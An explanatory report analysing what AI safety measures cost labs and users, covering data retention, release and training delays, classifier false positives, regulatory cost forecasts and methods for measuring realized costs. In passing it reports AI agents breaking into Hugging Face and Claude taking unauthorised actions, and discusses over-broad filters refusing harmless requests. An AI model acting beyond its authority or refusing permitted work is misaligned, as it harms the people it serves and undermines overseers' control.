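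Anthropic doesn't charge for this arrangement, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and its own staff to review the warnings. Protection may also change, because a bank's security team has strong reason to act on a warning about stolen passwords but perhaps less reason to report one of the bank's own executives.

While they waited for the new storage, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. This exemption immediately removed the burden of the retention rule, but also the protection the rule was meant to give. Anthropic has said that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse, which can stretch over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic may have judged these customers unlikely to be attackers, but it had also cited thefts of business customers' passwords as a reason for keeping the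 data.

### How many users switch models?

There is better evidence that customers were unhappy with the retention rule than that they left. The technology news site The Stack describes enterprise customers as "put off" by the rule, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that they pushed back, but neither gives the number who moved to another company's model. Customers did have an alternative. According to The Stack, OpenAI introduced a similar customer-storage policy in August, a month before Anthropic announced its own.

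Developers can also switch agents for a single task without closing an account. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 91% used at least two coding agents and 74% used at least three. If Claude Code blocks a task, most of them can give it to another agent within minutes. Anthropic would lose a little revenue. If the other agent was as good, the developer would lose only the time spent switching. Protection would then depend on the other agent's safeguards.

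Anthropic worked out the new storage arrangement with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. Companies that large can negotiate for months over a rule they dislike. A small firm that looked at the rule in June and chose another model would not have taken part in those discussions.

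## What does it cost to delay a model for safety?

Delaying a model affects every customer, because nobody outside the lab can use it before its release, whereas a company that dislikes a safety rule such as 30-day data retention can choose another model. The cost of a delay depends mostly on whether the lab loses the sales it would have made during that time or only makes them later.

### Lost value and postponed value

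In an invented example, a model earns $10 million a day, net of running costs, for 180 days until its successor replaces it. The lab releases the model 14 days late to fix a safety problem. If the successor still arrives on its original date, the model has only 166 days to earn money and the lab loses $140 million.

If the successor also arrives 14 days late, the model still gets its 180 days. The lab receives the same $1.8 billion two weeks later, and at 10% interest a year the wait costs

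$$\$1.8\text{ billion} \times 0.10 \times \frac{14}{365} \approx \$7\text{ million}.$$

A competitor can make the second case almost as expensive as the first. If it releases an equally good model during the two weeks, and 5% of customers switch to that model until the successor arrives, the lab loses 5% of $1.8 billion, or $90 million, in addition to the interest.

| What happens to the successor | Cost of a 14-day delay |
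|---|---|
| Arrives on its original date | $140 million |
| Arrives 7 days late | $73 million |
| Arrives 14 days late | $7 million |
| Arrives 14 days late, and 5% of customers switch to a rival | $97 million |

The $7 million covers only one model. If every later model is also 14 days late, the interest comes to a little over $50 million for a series of ten and approaches $140 million for an endless one. The lab in effect gives up two weeks of sales now and gets them back after its last model, and the later they come, the less they are worth today.

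If customers keep paying $6 million a day for the old model while they wait for the new one, the delay costs the lab only $4 million a day, and the largest loss from delay alone falls from $140 million to $56 million.

For users, the losses from a delay can be quite different. Someone who switches to an equally good rival loses very little. But Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and delaying a model like that could mean that a patient who needs a new drug this year dies before it arrives.

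### Releasing to some customers first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of security organisations and infrastructure providers. It released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that in less than three months Anthropic had gone from treating such a model as too disruptive for any existing safeguards to selling a public version.

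A staged release like this delays the model for everyone outside the first group. It costs less than holding the model back completely because the first group can use it immediately. If that group accounted for 20% of the value in the example, the loss would fall from $140 million to $112 million. The first users can also repair weaknesses in their software before potential attackers get a similar model, which counts as protection.

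Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much the public lost between April and June. Fable 5 was newer than Mythos Preview and cost less than half as much, so customers did not just get the same product later. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone in April. If that shortage would have held the model back for just as long, the safety delay caused no loss. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks at first, because it expected very high demand.

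### Accepting false positives to avoid a delay

Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with imprecise filters rather than wait longer. It wrote in its launch post that its priority was to release the model safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It later estimated that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months".

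The narrower biology filter arrived on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. Suppose it would have taken just as long without a launch, and that the delayed model was the hypothetical one that earns $10 million a day. If the successor's release date were fixed, waiting for the filter would have cost $590 million. Even if every interrupted session were worthless, a broad filter that interrupts 5% of sessions would cost $0.5 million a day, or $29.5 million over the same period, as long as the other sessions were unaffected.

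The choice is much closer if a delay would have moved the whole series back. Interest on $1.8 billion for 59 days is about $29 million, almost the same as the cost of the filter. Releasing early still looks better, because answers from a fallback are worth something and a rival could have taken customers during those two months. Biologists would have been without Fable 5's help until August either way, and the early release gave programmers the model in June. This comparison covers only cost, and an early release also exposes the public sooner to whatever the filters miss.

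The cost of suspending Fable 5 under US export controls should be counted separately from the cost of a voluntary delay. The lost sales were just as real, but Anthropic did not choose the suspension. A comparison of Fable 5's first two months of revenue with a forecast would have to exclude the days of suspension, or it would greatly overstate the cost of the biology filter.

### The delays of late 2026

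By November, labs were also delaying training. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, so that run was delayed for more than two weeks. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

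When Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, it also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Looking only at a model's release date would miss the loss to customers from delayed features.

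On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three further measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

- Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
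- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no security or safety incident prompted the training delay. Existing models stayed on sale.

Adding up the delays from these measures can overstate how long customers wait. Suppose the next model would have finished training in April, but the filters would not be ready until June. Starting the training six weeks later would move the finish to mid-May, and customers would still get the model in June. The 14-day wait need not delay customers either, because Anthropic could release a model to the public while keeping it out of its own research.

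### Why six weeks may amount to three days

The training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The estimate comes from the group's simulation of AI development, in which progress accelerates as AI improves and does more of the research. The simulation measures progress in effective compute, the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* how they set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a lab would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They prefer to measure how much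 AI already speeds up engineers and extrapolate the trend. To estimate the effect of a delay, the group compares when the simulation reaches a milestone with and without the delay.

The crucial assumption is that research continues while the training run waits. Pretraining is only the first stage of building a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A lab can keep improving that stage using models it has already pretrained.

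A simplified calculation shows how six weeks can shrink so much. If a lab works at speed v_old with its current model and would work at v_new with the next one, getting the next one d days late sets its research back by

$$d\left(1 - \frac{v_{\text{old}}}{v_{\text{new}}}\right).$$

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. If the next model would raise this to 1.8, an invented figure, a 42-day delay sets research back by 42 × (1 − 1.7/1.8), or 2.3 days. If the next model would double the current speed of research, the setback is 21 days. If a dangerous capability can come only from that training run, the setback is the full 42 days.

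A shorter wait can have a larger effect if it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same simulation to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The other estimates in the table are Lifland's.

| Wait before each new model may be used for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
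|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

For these figures, Lifland assumes that the lab keeps the rule throughout the acceleration. For the longer waits, he also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment.

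All the medians come from wide ranges, and the simulation recently got an important forecast wrong. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. New evidence implied that AI was doing so, and Lifland and his co-authors could not firmly establish why they had missed it. The estimate of two to three days could therefore be far off. The conclusion that the training delay matters less than a repeated wait seems safer, since it depends mainly on research continuing during the six weeks.

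Slowing the research itself would have a far larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the acceleration by a year. The company could use much of the freed computing power to serve customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51% in the paper's illustration. A lab with unmet demand might therefore earn more in the short run, though its future models would arrive later.

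### Too costly or too small?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies tend to be within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds 6–12 months. Others object to slowing down at all. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees a slowdown as help for a competitor. A page from Fudan University relays the argument that a lab which stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a general pause would probably end the boom and make it hard to restart.

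That last argument concerns a pause much longer than six weeks. For Anthropic's actual delay, the competitive loss and the effect on dangerous capabilities are closely linked. If the company's research slips by three days, it can't lose six weeks of its technical lead. It could still lose customers if its next product came out six weeks late, so the pause on general release could be more expensive than the pause in training.

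Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). This is weak evidence about the cost, because the price had been volatile and the essay also proposed legislation that would bind Anthropic's rivals.

Many critics think the delays are too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude before humans lose control, and calculates that waiting 14 days for each would delay that by 84 days. His figure is higher than Gould and Bostock's 37 days because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had earlier hoped for "an extra year or two", which even a 60-day wait would not provide. Lifland thinks that making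 the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, though he considers the 14-day wait useful practice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the earlier pauses were a good first step, but he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

Measuring the cost of the delay also requires verification. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay cost almost nothing. The staff changes are stronger evidence of a real cost. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. If they stayed there for only six weeks, that would be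 at least 600 person-weeks of skilled work, or more than 11 person-years.

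## Do advance estimates of safety costs run too high or too low?

The figures for the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay are forecasts that nobody can yet compare with the outcome. Environmental and workplace regulation has a longer record of such comparisons. US agencies have had to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules in advance since 1981, and economists sometimes check years later what a rule actually cost.

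*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, most of them from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). A forecast counted as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within the agency's margin of error. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three.

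Other reviews found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs, or none. A 2005 review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget found only slightly more overestimates than underestimates, according to Simpson (2011) in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* EPA (2014) reviewed five of its own rules and called the evidence "insufficient to draw broad conclusions" about its estimates. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules, including those five, and could not identify a general direction of error.

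| Review | Estimates compared | Too high | Too low | About right or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | 28 total costs | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Office of Management and Budget | 40 rules | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| EPA's five rules, as classified by Fraas and colleagues | 5 rules | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraas and colleagues, cost per unit | 8 rules | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fraas and colleagues, total cost | 3 rules | 2 | 0 | 1 |

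Many of the verdicts in the last three rows are based on partial data, such as capital costs alone or farms in one state. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons across 24 regulations and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

### Unit cost and quantity

Total cost is the cost per unit multiplied by the number of units, and an agency can misjudge either. In an earlier version of the study of 28 rules, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) give the example of a rule that an agency expects to cost 100 plants $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. If there turn out to be 150 plants, the rule costs $30 million, even though the agency was right about the cost per plant. If there are 200 plants and each spends $100,000, the total matches the forecast even though both estimates were wrong.

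The earlier version covers 25 rules and judges the parts separately:

| Forecast | Too high | Too low | About right | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

State and foreign agencies made half of the 12 overestimates of unit cost. EPA and OSHA overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. But both agencies tended to overestimate how much their rules would reduce hazards, which made their forecasts of total cost too high.

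### Why the estimates miss

Innovation can lower unit costs. When the US set new limits on sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, analysts expected scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, to remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide. The scrubbers typically removed about 95%. Plants also found that some older boilers could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal, rather than the 5% originally assumed. Agencies often leave such progress out of their forecasts because they have to show that firms can comply using known technology.

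An agency can also underestimate costs by counting on a technology that doesn't develop as expected. When EPA set quotas for renewable fuel in 2010, it expected far more ethanol from grasses and farm waste than producers managed to make. Fuel companies use tradable credits to prove that they have met the quotas. According to Morgenstern, the price of these credits exceeded EPA's cost estimates by up to 1,400% in 2013 and 2014, although speculation probably explains part of the rise.

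Incomplete compliance lowers both the costs and the benefits of a safety measure. Industry spent far less on OSHA's 1976 coke oven standard than the agency expected, mainly because compliance was incomplete. Harrington and colleagues point out that, paradoxically, underestimating the cost per plant can bring the total below the forecast, because firms may avoid the expensive measures. Similarly, users who switch off approval prompts in Claude Code save time but lose the protection.

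Agencies also misjudge the baseline, which is what would have happened without the rule. Forecasts for the sulphur dioxide limits left out about two million tons of reductions that railway deregulation and other changes would have caused anyway. OSHA greatly overestimated how many workers its cotton dust rule would affect.

### How researchers chose the cases

Researchers tend to study rules for which they can find data. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 paper used market incentives such as tradable permits, though only a tiny fraction of all rules do. Agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of those eight. Harrington and colleagues suggest that such rules are studied more often because costs are easier to observe when permits have a market price, and because economists are particularly interested in them.

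Fraas and colleagues add that the early reviews were small, often covered the same rules and sometimes used forecasts instead of actual outcomes. Nine of the cases in the 2005 White House review came from Harrington and colleagues, so the two reviews are not independent. Morgenstern describes a project that tried to avoid selection bias by studying whole classes of rules, but the data were not good enough.

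Simpson explains that even in a representative sample, a majority of overestimates would not prove bias. Suppose nine rules end up costing $70 million each and a tenth costs $370 million. A forecast of $100 million for every rule would be right on average but too high for nine of the ten. Real costs may well be lopsided like this, because a rule occasionally turns out to have both a high unit cost and a large number of units.

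Averaging the ratio of forecast cost to actual cost makes unbiased forecasts look too high. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the best forecast is $100 million. The ratio is then either 2 or 0.67, and the average of 1.33 looks like an overestimate of a third.

Simpson tried a better test on the 18 rules for which he could find usable totals. Actual cost rose by about 95 cents for each extra dollar of forecast cost, which is too close to a dollar to show a bias. With so few cases, though, the test could easily miss a bias of 10% or 15%. Individual forecasts ranged from about one-fifth to 11 times the actual cost. Simpson concludes that the main problem with the forecasts may be inaccuracy rather than bias.

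### Cheaper checks on more topics

The cost of classifiers for AI models also depends on how much computing they need and how many topics they cover. The extra computing for Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% in a year, partly because the percentages refer to different models. But the classifiers behind the 23.7% figure covered only chemical weapons, while those on Claude Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. More capable models can do more kinds of damage, so a forecast based on today's topics may be far too low for the next model.

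In a hypothetical example, a lab expects a classifier to check a million harmless requests a day for $2,000 in computing. It also expects the classifier to wrongly block 500 of them, losing the lab 10 cents on each. A year later, the lab has cut computing costs by 90% but has added several topics to the classifier, which now blocks 30,000 harmless requests a day.

| Cost per day | Forecast | A year later |
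|---|---|---|
| Computing | $2,000 | $200 |
| Wrongly blocked requests | $50 | $3,000 |
| Total | $2,050 | $3,200 |

Each check costs a tenth as much as before, but the total cost has risen by 56%. Coverage can also shrink, as it did when Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter.

Whether the lab's forecast was wrong depends on what the lab meant to predict. People who think regulation costs more than promised often have a whole programme in mind, such as Superfund. Critics say it began as a plan to clean up a few large toxic waste sites and then expanded. Harrington and colleagues deliberately left out this kind of growth and compared estimated with actual costs one rule at a time. An AI lab could find that every classifier costs less than expected while its safeguards as a whole cost more.

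Few AI safety measures have both a numerical forecast and a later measurement, so it is hard to tell whether advance estimates run too high or too low. The forecasts for auto mode and for OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests contained no numbers, and Anthropic withdrew its hidden limit on AI development before the estimate of the limit's reach could be tested. Uber's classifier comes closer to having both, since its rate of wrong blocks was no more than 1% in tests and in production, though neither figure counts the prompts that Uber's system rejects for being too long.

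### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A promised safety budget is also a cost on paper. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." It disbanded the team less than a year later.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the work of the safety team that was promised this share. All six said the team never received anything close to 20%. They also said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra computing power. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

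OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In a letter later in 2024, it described the pledge as a commitment of at least 20% of its secured computing to AI safety, which would let other teams' work count. Neither account shows how much computing OpenAI has given to safety research as a whole.

The pledge was also ambiguous about timing. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, 1–2% in the first year would have been on track, but the team did not last long enough to receive the rest.

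The word "secured" also limits the pledge to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power later quadrupled, the same amount would be only 5% of the new total. A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all future computing power would have overestimated it, even if OpenAI had kept it in full.

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team less computing power than it had promised, and one source told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The low spending therefore resembles incomplete compliance with a regulation and is not evidence that alignment research is cheaper than expected.

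### Which way are AI estimates likely to err?

Whether advance estimates run too high or too low probably depends on who makes them and why. When an agency underestimates the cost of a rule, the firms that have to pay are likely to complain. A lab that publishes the cost of its own safeguard faces less resistance and benefits if the figure looks low. The lab is more like officials who want a construction project approved. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of rail projects in eight US cities, where local officials underestimated costs and grossly overestimated ridership.

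A lab that opposes a proposed law has an incentive to overstate what it would cost. Simpson describes a study of industry's own cost forecasts for 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the actual cost. Regulators should therefore be wary of an AI company's estimate of what a new safety requirement would cost it, even if its figures for existing safeguards seem low.

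Estimates can also be unintentionally low because developers choose the safeguards that do best in tests. Suppose two classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, but a small test is equally likely to show 0.8% or 1.2% for each. A developer who picks the classifier with the lower result will see 0.9% on average. Testing the chosen classifier again on new requests would remove this error.

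The regulatory comparisons provide little evidence about deployment frictions because they mostly cover direct spending. Agencies do not usually count disrupted production or managers' lost time. Estimates of these hidden costs vary widely. Harrington and colleagues cite a steel industry study that found an extra dollar of reported spending on pollution control was associated with as much as $12 of total cost. They also cite a study of 11 industries that found only 80 cents, which suggests that savings elsewhere in the plants more than offset the hidden costs. InstructGPT's ease of use was a similar benefit that the tests did not measure.

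The evidence suggests that the computing cost of each check will fall after a safeguard's first version. It doesn't show that total costs generally end up above or below forecast, because coverage, compliance and users' reactions can move them either way. Individual forecasts in regulation have been so inaccurate that anyone planning around a published AI safety cost should allow for large errors in both directions.

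## How can realized cost be measured in practice?

Once a safety measure is in use, a lab can replace its forecast of the cost with a measurement. Random assignment is the most reliable of several ways to estimate what users would have done without the measure.

### Random assignment

A lab could divide its users into two groups at random, apply the measure to one group and compare the value that each group gets from the service. Random assignment should make biologists and heavy users about equally common in both groups, and a rival's new model would affect both. The difference in value includes the loss from requests that users never send, which don't appear in a log of refusals.

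In a trial, the lab should assign each user, rather than each request, to a group, because someone who has just been refused may hold back the next question too. The trial will still miss some losses. A bank that rejects the product because of its data rules never enters the trial, and a two-week trial can't show habits that take months to form.

Withholding a safeguard against severe harm would be dangerous. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) point out in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* that unmoderated social media users may harm others, and that malicious people could exploit an experiment that withholds moderation. Someone seeking help with a weapon could open new accounts until one landed in the unprotected group. Withholding the safeguard could also be unlawful if a law or contract requires it.

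The lab could run two safer trials that leave a filter in place for everyone. The first compares two filters that the lab considers strong enough. It measures the difference between their costs, but not the cost of either compared with no filter. The second sends a few plainly harmless requests to the fallback at random, with users' consent, to measure how much they lose by getting a weaker answer.

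### Counting everyone who was offered the measure

Suppose a lab gives 1,000 randomly chosen developers an agent with approval prompts and another 1,000 the same agent without them. Each developer without prompts gets $10 of value a day from the agent. Of the developers given prompts, 600 keep them on and lose $1 of that value a day each, 300 switch them off and lose nothing, and 100 abandon the product and lose the full $10.

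The total loss is $1,600 a day, or $1.60 for each developer who was offered the prompts. The lab would report $1.00 if it analysed only the 600 who kept the prompts, or 67 cents if it analysed only the 900 who still used the product. Both figures would leave out the developers who reacted most strongly.

Medical researchers avoid this error with an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, warns that participants excluded after assignment are unlikely to be representative. But *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* reviewed trials from four leading medical journals and found that 22% of those that claimed to use intention-to-treat had left out people who did not receive their assigned treatment.

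### Requests near the threshold

If a classifier flags every request that scores above 0.50, a request scoring 0.51 goes to the fallback and one scoring 0.49 gets a normal answer. The two requests, and the people who sent them, are probably similar. The lab can compare what those people do next, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity design. This is almost as good as an experiment, and the lab doesn't have to change anything.

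Horta Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a dataset of 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's threshold did not settle every case, since a user's report could also lead to a deletion, so they divided one jump by another:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{Y_{\text{above}} - Y_{\text{below}}}{T_{\text{above}} - T_{\text{below}}},$$

where Y is the average outcome and T is the share of comments deleted. In an AI service, suppose the classifier and other checks flag 85% of requests just above the threshold and 5% of those just below. If users just above it send four fewer requests in the following week, each flag costs 4/0.80, or five, requests.

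On Facebook, deleting a first-time offender's comment reduced their comments over the next week by about 4.6, compared with about 13 written by people just below the deletion threshold. Over 28 days, the estimated reduction was only 2.0 and could have been zero. A lab that tracked its users for just a week might therefore mistake a temporary drop in use for a lasting one. However, people whose threatening comments Facebook deletes may react differently from a scientist whose harmless question an AI service refuses.

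The design covers only borderline cases. A broad biology filter might often refuse harmless requests that the classifier scores at 0.95, and the design cannot measure the cost of those refusals. Facebook had already hidden many of the comments just below the deletion threshold, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing. In an AI service, many of the requests just below the threshold could come from people who reworded them until they passed, which would make the comparison less reliable. The lab also has to link scores to later behaviour, which privacy law or a zero data retention agreement may forbid.

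### Before and after an update

When a lab changes a classifier, it can compare usage before and after. To separate the effect of the change from other causes, it needs a comparison group that the change did not affect. If biologists' use rises 30% after a biology filter is narrowed, and programmers' use rises 10%, the change may account for the remaining 20 percentage points. This assumes that both groups' use would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

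Anthropic made such a study possible in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for individual and team plans but not for enterprise customers. Comparing the change in output among all team customers with the change among all enterprise customers would avoid the self-selection behind Anthropic's 25% figure. The difference could also reflect a pricing change, because a week earlier Anthropic had stopped charging individual and team plans for the classifier's tokens.

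A before-and-after study adds no risk if the lab would have made the update anyway. But loosening a filter only to measure the effect would expose the public to the same danger as running a trial with an unprotected group.

### Shadow deployments and benchmarks

A shadow deployment can run an old classifier and a new one on the same requests, whereas the refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues compared came from different weeks. Like any shadow test, it can't measure how users would react to the new classifier. The lab also has to keep an existing safeguard active during the test, and when that safeguard ends a conversation, the new classifier can't be tested on the requests that would have followed.

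Benchmarks are further from real use because they have no users. Their results also depend on how the tester scores flagged tasks. Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 100 tasks, the main model solves 60 of the other 80, and the fallback solves 8 of the flagged 20. The score is 68% if the tester counts the fallback's answers, 60% if flagged tasks count as failures, and 75% if flagged tasks are excluded.

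| Scoring rule | Score | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback answers count | 68% | Service for customers who use the fallback |
| Refusals count as failures | 60% | Service for customers without a fallback |
| Untouched tasks only | 75% | The main model on tasks that the classifier leaves alone |

To calculate the classifier's cost from these scores, the tester also needs the unguarded model's score on all 100 tasks. If the unguarded model solves 14 of the 20 flagged tasks, it scores 74%, so the classifier lowers the score by six points with the fallback and 14 without it. The lab should run the unguarded model on dangerous tasks only in a secure setting, and outside testers usually can't run it at all.

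Testers may not know which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5 handed a task to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the answer didn't show the switch, and testers had to search a separate log to find it. Anthropic could also retune the classifiers at any time, so a score is hard to interpret without a test date.

### How many requests are enough?

Very low rates need very large samples. To estimate a false-positive rate p to within a margin E at 95% confidence, a lab needs about

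$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

independent harmless requests. For a rate of 0.05% and a margin of 0.01 percentage points, that is

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.0005 \times 0.9995}{0.0001^2} \approx 192{,}000.$$

Even this sample would contain only about 96 false positives, and chance could easily change that number to 77 or 115. A sample of 5,000, the size Sharma and colleagues used for the first Constitutional Classifiers, would contain two or three. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode on 10,000 actions. That is about 40 mistakes, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 0.28% to 0.52%.

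These figures assume that requests are independent. If each user contributes 20 requests, and the outcomes for any two requests from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the sample has to be 2.9 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 557,000 requests. Comparing two classifiers takes an even larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.05% to 0.04%, a lab would need about 706,000 independent requests for each classifier.

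A large service may receive that many in a day. The most affected users are also easier to study than the average rate suggests, because their requests are wrongly flagged more often. If a classifier wrongly flags 20% of toxicologists' requests, about 1,540 requests are enough to estimate that rate to within two percentage points.

### When the labels are wrong

Someone also has to decide which refusals were mistakes, and labs often give such work to a language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's errors distort the result. If θ is the true rate, the judge will on average report

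$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta),$$

where q₁ is the share of real cases that the judge recognises and q₀ is the share of other cases that it correctly passes over.

Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests, and a judge reads every exchange to measure that rate. If the judge recognises 90% of the wrongful refusals but also mislabels about 0.1% of the other exchanges as wrongful refusals, it will report a rate of 0.145%. That is nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the cases it reports will be errors.

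Lee and colleagues correct for this by solving the equation for θ:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The correction works well for common events, but for rare ones it needs a very precise value of q₀. If the judge is actually right about 99.95% of other cases but the lab believes it is right about 99.9%, the corrected rate comes out below zero. Measuring q₀ to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 human-labeled cases, twice as many as measuring the refusal rate directly would.

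An automated judge can also miss most of the problems it is meant to detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied automated judges of AI agents that handle transactions, and concluded that a reported rate of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate of problems unless people also label some cases.

For refusals, a lab can avoid most of this problem by having people review only the flagged requests. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of a million requests, and 400 of the 500 are harmless. If reviewers misjudge 5% of the harmless requests and 5% of the harmful ones, they will count about 385 as harmless. The lab would then estimate that 0.0385% of all requests were harmless but flagged, when the true figure is 0.04%. This method doesn't help with vague answers, because no log records them. To find those, people have to compare a sample of the model's answers with and without the measure.

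### Why asking users is not enough

People can be wrong even about whether something speeds them up or slows them down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a randomized trial of AI coding tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one.

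For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results correspond to these times:

| Source | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured in the trial | 119 minutes |

The developers still believed that AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%. The trial tested AI tools, not safety measures, but users who misjudge the effect of a whole set of tools by about 40 percentage points could easily misjudge the effect of a filter or an approval prompt.

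The slowdown finding itself is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

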